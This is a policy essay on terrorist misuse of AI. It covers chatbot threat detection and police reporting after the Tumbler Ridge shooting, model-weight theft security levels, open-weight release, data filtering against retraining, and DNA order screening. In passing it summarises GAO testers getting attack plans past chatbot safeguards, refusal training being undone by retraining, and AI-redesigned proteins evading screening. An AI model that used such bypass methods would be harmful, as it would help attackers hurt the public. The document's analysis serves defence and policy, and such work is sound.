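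Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, blames a lack of corporate will rather than technical limits, according to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. He has a good case about careless users. If Claude can reliably discourage a boy who reveals his plans, other companies' chatbots probably could too. But Claude was also among the four chatbots that GAO's investigators got past a few months later. A company that copied the best current practice would probably refuse many more impulsive teenagers, but it might not stop many more determined adults.

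### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1.2 billion people use a hosted model and 1,000 of them are planning attacks. The company has a detector that catches 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of everyone else. It flags 990 plotters and about 120,000 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is therefore

990 ÷ (990 + 120,000) ≈ 0.8 percent,

or about one in 122. The detector is extremely accurate, but there are 1.2 million users for every plotter, so even a tiny error rate produces a huge number of false alarms.

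Catching the last 1 percent of plotters would flag only ten more people, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would spare 108,000 innocent people from being flagged. So even though missed plotters make the news, a company with a detector like this should work mainly on reducing false alarms.

These invented numbers probably overstate how well the detector would work. A plotter may never mention his plan, or may ask only questions that thousands of curious people also ask. There may also be far fewer than 1,000 plotters. ICCT found at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America in almost two years. With 100 plotters, the same detector would raise 99 true alarms and still about 120,000 false ones.

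Human review can improve these odds with a manageable amount of work. Spending ten minutes on each flagged account would take about 20,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 13 people. How much this would help depends on how well the reviewers can tell plotters from other flagged users.

| Stage | Plotters | Other people | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 1.2 million |
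| The detector flags | 990 | 120,000 | 1 in 122 |
| Staff refer, if they pass on 1% of the innocent | 792 | 1,200 | 2 in 5 |
| Staff refer, if they pass on 10% of the innocent | 792 | 12,000 | 1 in 16 |

In both versions, staff recognise 80 percent of the plotters. The more pessimistic version may be closer to the truth, because the detector flags the innocent people who sound most like plotters. These might be novelists, people venting anger, or people who fantasise about violence but will never commit any. Reviewers who read the same conversations are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

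Companies can therefore reasonably act on weak evidence only if the action is mild. Refusing one answer to each of 120,000 innocent people would annoy them briefly. Banning them all would be a serious injustice if they relied on the service for work. Sending their conversations to the police would invade their privacy and make the 990 useful reports hard to find.

### When should a company tell the police?

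In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to alert the police. They banned the account but did not contact the police. OpenAI later explained in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting them.

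In February 2026 the account's owner, Jesse Van Rootselaar, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard. The school shooting is not known to have been terrorism, but a company that finds a possible terrorist faces the same choice.

Detection worked in this case, but the steps that followed failed. The ban did little because the shooter opened a second account. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that OpenAI found that account only after the shooter's name became public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police, DW reported.

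The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. It claims that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders overruled them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). If that is true, better detectors or more reviewers would not have helped, because the people who read the shooter's conversations had already recognised the danger. No court has tested the claim. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to hand over the conversations, so the public can't judge how clear the warning was.

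The province argues, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." It could have, but the attack came about eight months after the ban, and a call's effect would have depended on what officers found and what the law let them do. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and their families. It argues that the claims belong in British Columbia, partly because the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools.

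Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Judging the old threshold fairly requires knowing how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025 and led to nothing. If there were ten, OpenAI should plainly have reported them all, but the answer is much less obvious if there were 50,000.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting threats. It used to look for a target, a means and a time for the planned violence. According to Engadget, it will now report a threat it considers imminent and credible even if the user hasn't revealed these details. The company said it would have reported the shooter's first account under the new rules, and promised a contact point for Canadian police. The Canadian government, which considered OpenAI's silence a failure, threatened to regulate chatbots if companies could not show they had proper safeguards.

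A rough calculation shows the trade-off in setting the threshold. Suppose one in 1,000 people reported under a looser rule is going to carry out an attack, an attack kills four people on average, and reporting an attacker prevents the attack half the time. Each report then saves an average of 0.001 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.002 lives, or one life for every 500 reports. Some people would accept 500 police enquiries to save a life. Others would point out that nearly all the enquiries would disturb harmless people, and that an armed visit to someone in a mental-health crisis can end badly. If one in 20 were going to attack, ten reports would save a life and few people would object.

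The law leaves companies some discretion. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act allows, but does not require, online services to give the authorities a user's messages without a warrant if the services believe in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services that suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the authorities promptly, although its drafters mainly had in mind platforms that store what users post.

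A clear legal duty to report would prevent executives from staying silent to avoid embarrassment and would hold every company to the same rule. But a company that faces a large fine for missing an attacker, and no penalty for reporting an innocent person, will report every doubtful case. Limiting the duty to serious and specific threats, and requiring a human check before each report, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

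Privacy is the strongest objection to looser rules. People tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell only a doctor, a priest or a lawyer. Some people who are frightened by their own violent thoughts will stop talking about them if they expect the company to report them to the police. That would be a loss if the chatbot would have steered them towards help rather than encouraged them. Committed plotters, meanwhile, have the most reason to switch to a model they can run privately.

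Mistakes would also affect some groups more than others. A detector trained on past jihadist cases might flag a Muslim student writing about the theology of jihad far more often than a Christian student writing about the Crusades. Governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and some apply the word to peaceful opponents. A company with users around the world therefore has to decide which police forces to help as well as which users to report.

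### Sharing information and taking stock

A ban by one company achieves little if the user can go to another or, like Boko Haram's AI units, already has accounts with several. Companies can reduce this problem by telling each other what they find.

GNET notes that nearly all the leading AI developers or their parent companies already belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that also backs GNET. GIFCT runs a working group on AI. In 2025 its three working groups had 178 participants from 40 countries, according to GIFCT (2025). Of these, 38 percent came from technology companies, 23 percent from governments, and the rest from civil society, including universities.

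GIFCT's older information-sharing system does not suit chatbots well. Its members exchange digital fingerprints of terrorist videos and images, which let one company recognise a file that another has already found. Conversations have no such fingerprint, because two plotters will ask for the same thing in different words. AI companies would have to share something else. Descriptions of how people misuse their models would reveal little about any individual. Sharing names, email addresses or payment details can stop a banned plotter from moving to a competitor, but a single false alarm could also shut an innocent person out of every major service.

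Governments could help by testing models for more kinds of misuse. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that the US government's agreements with the main AI companies on pre-release testing focus on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. Hadley wants terrorist misuse tested as a separate category. His organisation promotes its own benchmark, so he has a stake in this proposal, but GAO's results support it. All four plans its investigators obtained were for conventional attacks, which fall outside those three subjects.

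In March 2026 August Pfluger, a Republican congressman, asked GAO to study how AI had changed what violent extremists can do, and how police and intelligence agencies work with technology companies to detect and limit extremists' use of AI (Pfluger, 2026). GAO accepted the request but was waiting for staff to become free, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*. The covert tests were a separate project, requested by Senator Maggie Hassan.

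Pfluger also sponsored the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess how terrorist organisations' use of generative AI threatens the United States every year. The House of Representatives passed it in November 2025. The Senate had not voted on it by March 2026, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026).

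A yearly assessment would be cheap and could replace some of the guesswork, though it would not stop an attack. Its focus on organisations is a weakness, because many of the known Western cases involve people acting alone. AI can also change a lot in a year, so officials would need to update their findings when much stronger models come out. The assessment would be most useful if companies had to say how many accounts they flagged, how many they reported, and how many of those reports led the police to a real plot. With those figures, Congress could work out whether one report in 16 was right or one in 1,000, and set a reporting rule accordingly.

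## Does keeping model weights out of public hands keep them from terrorists?

A company can monitor its model only while the weights stay on servers that it or a trusted partner controls, so it loses this ability if someone steals the weights or it publishes them. Withholding the weights keeps the most capable AI from terrorists, but at present only for months, because other developers soon publish models that are nearly as good.

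Almost everyone agrees that companies should stop thieves from taking model weights. Publishing weights is much more controversial, because it has large benefits. But for someone worried about terrorism, a leaked model and a published one pose the same problem, because the company can't recall the copies, keep their safeguards in place or see how people use them. Running a copy is also cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the computing cost for the models of that time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

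Keeping model weights private would not have stopped most of the attackers described so far, because they mostly used hosted models. They had little reason to run a model privately when the hosted ones answered enough of their questions. But these cases are a biased sample, since someone who runs a model on his own computer leaves no record with an AI company. Plotters will also have more reason to switch to open models if hosted services become stricter. So restricting open weights achieves little while hosted models still help attackers, but it matters more as monitoring of hosted models improves.

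### How hard is it to steal a model?

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers that a company at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
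| SL2 | Professional hackers who make an opportunistic or moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees and well-resourced terrorist organisations |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, a company keeps the weights on guarded servers and off employees' own devices. SL3 adds protection against insiders, for example by letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 relies on special hardware, which can limit how fast data leaves the building. At SL5, the company stores the weights, except for copies that serve customers, on a network with no outside connection.

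RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, the top security level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. In 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offered a first version of detailed requirements, so it was still partly unsettled what developers would need to build. RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a model could not be secure unless access was limited to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

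Companies mostly promise to apply stronger protections if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, usually for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's tighter security for Claude Opus 4 is an example, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) notes that nobody has really tested whether these policies work or would survive commercial pressure. Outsiders can't easily check the security measures either, because describing them fully would help thieves.

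The levels also depend on what attackers can do, and AI is changing that. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A gang that could not have found such a flaw itself may now be able to afford an attack that exploits it. Defenders can use AI too, so the overall effect is uncertain, but a company that met SL3 in 2024 can't assume that the same measures are still enough.

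RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in the same category as crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, but it rated the category by its most capable members, so the rating doesn't show that a terrorist group could steal model weights from a leading AI company. A group with as little technical skill as Boko Haram can get useful answers far more easily by paying for a subscription.

Terrorists could still benefit if somebody else stole a model and published it. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model by early 2024, and arguably two. The clearest case was Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta had shared the weights with approved researchers, and a copy soon appeared on file-sharing networks without an outsider having to break in.

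Whether a stolen model reaches terrorists depends on the thief's motives. A government that steals a model to catch up with a rival has good reason to keep it secret, but might share it with an armed group it sponsors. A criminal gang might sell copies. An angry employee or a political activist might release it publicly. SL3 should therefore stop most of the kinds of thieves who are most likely to spread a model.

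For preventing terrorism, getting every leading developer to SL3 would probably achieve more than getting one of them to SL5. If five companies have similarly capable models, each with a 2 percent chance a year of a public leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent a year. That falls to 4.9 percent if all five halve their risk, but only to 7.8 percent if one company makes its model impossible to steal. Governments worried about espionage may reasonably have different priorities.

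A competitor can also catch up without stealing any weights. It can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, which RAND lists as a way of copying a model. It can also learn how the hosted model was trained. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of this know-how can leak in a brief conversation. If the competitor then publishes its own model's weights, the original developer's security has only delayed terrorists' access.

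### How long does secrecy last?

The length of the delay depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months. The institute had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

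In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were six to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Across a broader range of skills, it found that they had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months, so it isn't clear that the overall gap is closing.

These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

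None of these estimates measures the lag in planning a bombing or making a pathogen. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. James Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that other leading open models did about as well. So the lag may already have been close to zero on some skills that matter for terrorism.

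The cost of a given ability can also fall quickly. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, with Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model released five months earlier that had similar skill on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both always solved, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 and Claude cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, where the hosted model it matched cost only about two and a half times as much. AISI used advertised prices, so the true computing costs may differ.

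Hardware adds a further delay for some attackers. The largest open models need expensive servers, which a lone plotter is unlikely to own. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the leading models from a year earlier or less. A plotter can also rent a server, or use a company that runs open models for its customers, which would restore some chance of detection if the company monitors how they are used.

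**Turning the lag into lives.** In the invented country from earlier, AI added ten expected deaths a year by doubling the chance that a biological attack succeeds. Now assume that this happens only when attackers can use a model without safeguards. The benefit of keeping a new model's weights private is then

**deaths avoided = yearly deaths from free access × share that hosted safeguards prevent × delay in years.**

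| Time until an equally capable open model appears | If hosted safeguards always work | If they work half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 months | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 2 years | 20 | 10 |

Delaying terrorists' access can help repeatedly, because new hosted models keep appearing. If terrorists' use of each year's models would add another ten deaths a year, keeping them six months behind would save about five lives every year. If progress stopped, the benefit would end once open models caught up. The delay also gives defenders time to prepare, and their preparations could prevent more harm than the delay itself.

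The more successfully governments discourage open release, the more they need companies to protect the weights that remain private. Suppose hosted safeguards always work and an equally capable open model will appear six months after launch. A leak two months after launch then gives attackers four extra months of access, which by the same arithmetic causes 3.3 expected deaths. If no such open model will appear for two years, the same leak causes 18.

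### Why publish weights at all?

If secrecy only delays access, its value has to be weighed against what people lose by it. Much safety research needs direct access to weights, because asking a model questions doesn't show how it works inside. Owners also update or remove hosted models, which makes it hard for scientists to repeat each other's experiments.

Open weights also reduce the power of a few companies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million in rented computing. A small business without that much money can adapt the finished model and compete with larger firms. It can also decide what its version should refuse, a choice that the owner of a hosted model makes for all its users.

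These benefits are limited, since publishing the weights doesn't reveal what data the developer used or reduce the concentration of power among chip-makers. But someone who wants to restrict open models because of terrorism still has to count the lost research and competition as harms, even if they are harder to measure than deaths.

Open models can also help security, because defenders can adapt them and run them on their own systems without sending secrets to an AI company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated,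 because criminals can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

Delangue's argument works much better for hacking than for terrorism in general. Defenders can fix a software flaw once and send the repair to everyone, but they can't protect crowded streets that way. A biologist might use an open model to design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to test it, make it and get it to patients.

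### Does each new release add only a little risk?

Supporters of openness often reply that a new model adds little danger if the same help is already available. The best-known version of this marginal-risk argument comes from Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their colleagues in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They examined seven studies of how people might misuse open models and found that six left out important steps. A study of biological weapons, for example, showed that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet.

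Kapoor and colleagues thought the added risk from open models was already considerable for fake sexual images of real people, and low for finding software flaws automatically. They found too little evidence to judge the added risk for biological weapons. They also asked analysts to consider how easily society could defend itself against a new risk, and to state their assumptions, so that people who disagreed could see why.

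Their paper came out in February 2024, soon after two studies found no significant benefit from AI for planning biological attacks. Since then, AI has clearly helped beginners with computer-based biology problems. That makes it harder to argue that a capable open model adds nothing beyond what a search engine provides, though a developer can still argue that its model adds nothing beyond other open models.

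This second comparison has a serious weakness, which is that small increases in risk can compound. If developers accept any release that adds no more than 5 percent to the risk left by the one before, then after 20 releases the risk can reach 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7 times, what it was at the start, even though every release passed the test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open release with the previous one a "slippery slope".

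This criticism applies less to Kapoor and colleagues than to some people who borrow their argument, because their framework starts from a world without open models. The framework allows other comparisons too, but a developer that compares a new model only with the last release leaves out the comparison that would reveal the build-up.

Even so, comparing a model with the latest alternatives is useful because it shows what would happen if this developer alone held back. If five equally capable open models are already available, withholding a sixth protects nobody. But it is a mistake to use this comparison to decide what all developers should do. Suppose five companies are about to publish equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that holding back alone would change nothing, because the other four will publish anyway. But if all five held back, they would prevent the whole increase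 in risk.

The marginal-risk argument is therefore a good defence for a single developer but a poor one for a government that could set rules for all developers. A government could compare a new model's risk with the risk from models already available, and also with the risk on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. The first comparison would keep it from banning models that add no risk, and the second would show when many small increases had added up to a large one.

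### Can developers leave the dangerous parts out?

Training a model to refuse doesn't remove what it has learned, so a small amount of retraining can often undo the refusals. Researchers have therefore tried to stop models from learning dangerous material in the first place.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch on filtered data. Software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the collection. In another version, an AI model selected which flagged documents to keep in part of the data. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

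The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information that a user gave them in conversation or that they found with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues added other protections to deal with this, but no combination stopped every attack they tried.

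Filtering whole documents also throws away a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and fragments instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to make models bad at medicine but still good at biology. Their largest filtered model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

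Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further in November. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them during training to push the model away from medical knowledge. An attacker then needed about 20 times as much medical text to restore the largest model's knowledge as with filtering alone. That was still only 2.1 million tokens, which is about as much text as 20 books and about 0.01 percent of the text used in the original training.

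The amount of retraining in *DETER* isn't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two papers used different subjects and different tests of recovery. But the gap shows why a statement such as "20 times harder" isn't enough to judge a safeguard without knowing how hard the attack was to begin with.

All these models were small. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, or individual weights, while Z.ai has published a model with a trillion. In both 2026 studies, the methods worked better with larger models, but neither tested a model with more than 1.8 billion parameters.

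Filtering is best suited to countering biological weapons, because some of the necessary knowledge is specialised and most users will never need it. It could do much less about conventional attacks. A developer couldn't remove what Boko Haram's commanders reportedly learned about equipment and transport without making the model worse for mechanics, hikers and delivery firms.

### Releasing in stages

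*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes several options a developer has between keeping weights secret for ever and publishing them on the first day. Z.ai, one of the companies that gains most from open release, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety.

It sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish green-zone models with ordinary precautions. They should release yellow-zone models in stages or only to approved users, and hold back red-zone models while they reassess the risk. The dividing lines should be stricter than for hosted models, since the developer can't add protection after release.

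Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people could use it through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. This gave defenders a head start. But GLM-5.3 also wrote Firefox attacks for about $1,000 each, so Z.ai evidently released a model that could still do harm. After the last stage of a staged release, people can download the same model as they could after an immediate one.

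Developers can instead give weights only to approved users, but the weights can easily leak, as LLaMA's did. Each approved laboratory is another place they can leak from. Letting researchers study the model on the developer's own machines would be safer, though it would be less convenient and make their research less independent.

**Testing the altered model.** However a release is staged, developers should test what the model could do if someone altered it before they release the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to retrain their own models for harmful purposes and measure the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. James Zhang reports that OpenAI found the release could add new biological capabilities but published the model anyway, at a time when other open models performed about as well.

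Testers also have to decide which attackers to consider. James Zhang suggests describing them by six attributes, including their technical skill, money and time. An ordinary user may be unable to retrain a model, while a professional team can. But Tse and colleagues warn that such a team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the result for ordinary users to download. A test that assumes every attacker works alone would miss this risk. The risk is more than theoretical, since Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark includes two models whose safeguards were deliberately removed.

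Careful tests can show that a model is dangerous but, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026, they "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang). A company can correct an overlooked danger in a hosted model after release, but not in a model whose weights it has published, which is a good reason to leave a wider margin for error with open weights.

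Most people get open models from a few websites, and many run them through cloud companies. Both could refuse to host versions altered for harmful purposes. The cloud companies could also monitor how customers use the models, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Kapoor and colleagues thought such a crackdown was feasible for models that people had altered to make fake sexual images, but they doubted anyone could stop the original models from spreading. The same distinction makes sense for terrorism. Removing a model built to give bomb-making advice would do very little harm to legitimate users. Determined people could still trade copies on file-sharing networks, but a curious teenager would be less likely to come across one.

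Rules in this area are still undeveloped. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese standards body, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to define prohibited uses and security duties more clearly. Such a recommendation could influence what reputable websites do, but it has no effect on people who deliberately avoid them.

### What would the law require before release?

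American proposals became stricter during 2026. In July, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The same month, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described another House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A Senate draft reported by September would have let the government block models, imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

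By early December Congress had three major proposals before it, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer would have to do:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
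- **The MONITOR Act** would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

For open weights, the timing of a government's powers matters more than their strength. An order to shut down a hosted model can take effect within hours, but the same order would do almost nothing about an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Of the three proposals, the MONITOR Act therefore fits open weights best, because it requires approval before release. It could also do the most damage to openness if officials were slow or refused approval whenever they were unsure. An 18-month wait is also long when open models catch up with hosted ones in well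 under a year.

The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing leading models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reported in August that it did not cover open models. Those are the models for which review before release matters most. State laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 53, for example, requires leading developers to publish how they manage serious risks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such duties. A published plan makes a reckless release easier to criticise but doesn't prevent it.

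The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open licence from some documentation duties. They lose that exemption if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. This division is sensible because it spares small projects. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and smaller models keep gaining abilities that once required large ones.

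National rules also have limited reach. The leading open models in AISI's and Epoch AI's recent hacking tests came from Z.ai and DeepSeek, both Chinese companies. If American developers alone stopped publishing weights, terrorists would still have access to those models, and American researchers and businesses would depend on them more. An agreement that included China could lengthen the delay considerably. Z.ai has now signed on to a framework under which developers would hold back models that cross certain thresholds. This is a modest reason to think such an agreement is possible, though the framework is voluntary and Z.ai itself would decide when its model had crossed a threshold.

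## Can defences make AI-aided attacks fail?

If open models keep catching up with hosted ones, controls on AI can only delay attackers. Some people therefore want to put more effort into defences that work whatever model an attacker uses, such as checks on who buys synthetic DNA. These defences look most promising against biological attacks, though most are unfinished, and they do the least to stop knife attacks.

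### Preparing while there is time

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a popular name, "d/acc", in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The name is short for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to hurt them, without putting a small group in charge of everyone's safety. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made invasion difficult and so helped it survive with a weak central government.

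AI safety researchers objected that society might have only a few years to build these defences. Buterin (2025), the best-known advocate of defence, called that the most compelling criticism he had received in *d/acc*. His main answer was legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. That would give every laboratory and power company a reason to secure its systems. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to slow AI down by cutting the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

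In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made the argument about time more precise. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to people who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. She points out that training the best model costs more each year, so only a few companies can do it and governments can watch them. But once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, and terrorists need only a fixed level, such as enough to help a beginner make a known virus. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

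Toner calls the time between a new ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, a government knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The government can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, or by forecasting the ability before any model has it. She says the buffer may still be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once.

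Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more worried about the downsides of controls on AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that lasting control would require licences for models and limits on open weights, and that a single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat these measures. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central".

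These are good reasons to expect controls on AI to become less effective over time, but they don't show that the defences will work. That depends on the defence and the kind of attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) earlier presented adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI, which is easier to justify than treating it as a replacement.

### Checking DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, and laboratories usually order it from a company. The company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the buyer got help from Claude, a stolen model or a textbook.

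It also covers AI that no chatbot company can monitor. Biologists use specialised models to design proteins and genomes, and many of these models are open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis in which 61.5 percent of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Scientists have already used such models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. The review found no published study in which scientists had built and tested a new human pathogen designed by AI. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants governments to build layers of defence before that changes.

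Some people are at least asking AI for help, though they aren't necessarily terrorists. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude how to enhance pathogens or toxins.

**The new American policy.** On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced a DNA-screening system that relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must now buy synthetic DNA and DNA-printing machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders with software approved by the standards agency NIST. The machines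 must not print anything that approved software hasn't cleared.

NIST will also send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a report in *Science* in which three experts welcomed the policy or the idea behind it but saw other limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it applies only in the United States and leaves out printing machines already in use. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work it has to do in a short time.

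When only some suppliers screen orders, attackers can choose one that doesn't. Suppose four in five suppliers screen, and each catches nine in ten dangerous orders. Screening then stops 72 percent of attackers who pick a supplier at random (0.8 × 0.9), but none who know which suppliers don't screen. A law requiring the remaining fifth to screen would therefore stop more attackers than better screening software at the other suppliers.

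Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set similar targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to check both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want governments and companies to avoid revealing which suppliers might let an order through. Withholding this information would help while screening is incomplete, but make it harder for the public to identify careless companies.

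**Does screening work?** Tests show that it can catch dangerous orders but needs constant updating. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an experiment in which researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins to look less like the originals. Existing screening software missed some of them. The researchers warned the software's makers, and updated versions caught many more. Nobody knows how many real attackers screening has stopped or deterred.

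A supplier also sees only its own orders, so shared records could reveal a pattern that no single company would notice. But legitimate customers may not want competitors to learn what they are working on. The SecureDNA system reduces this problem by using cryptography to check an order without revealing the order or the list of dangerous sequences.

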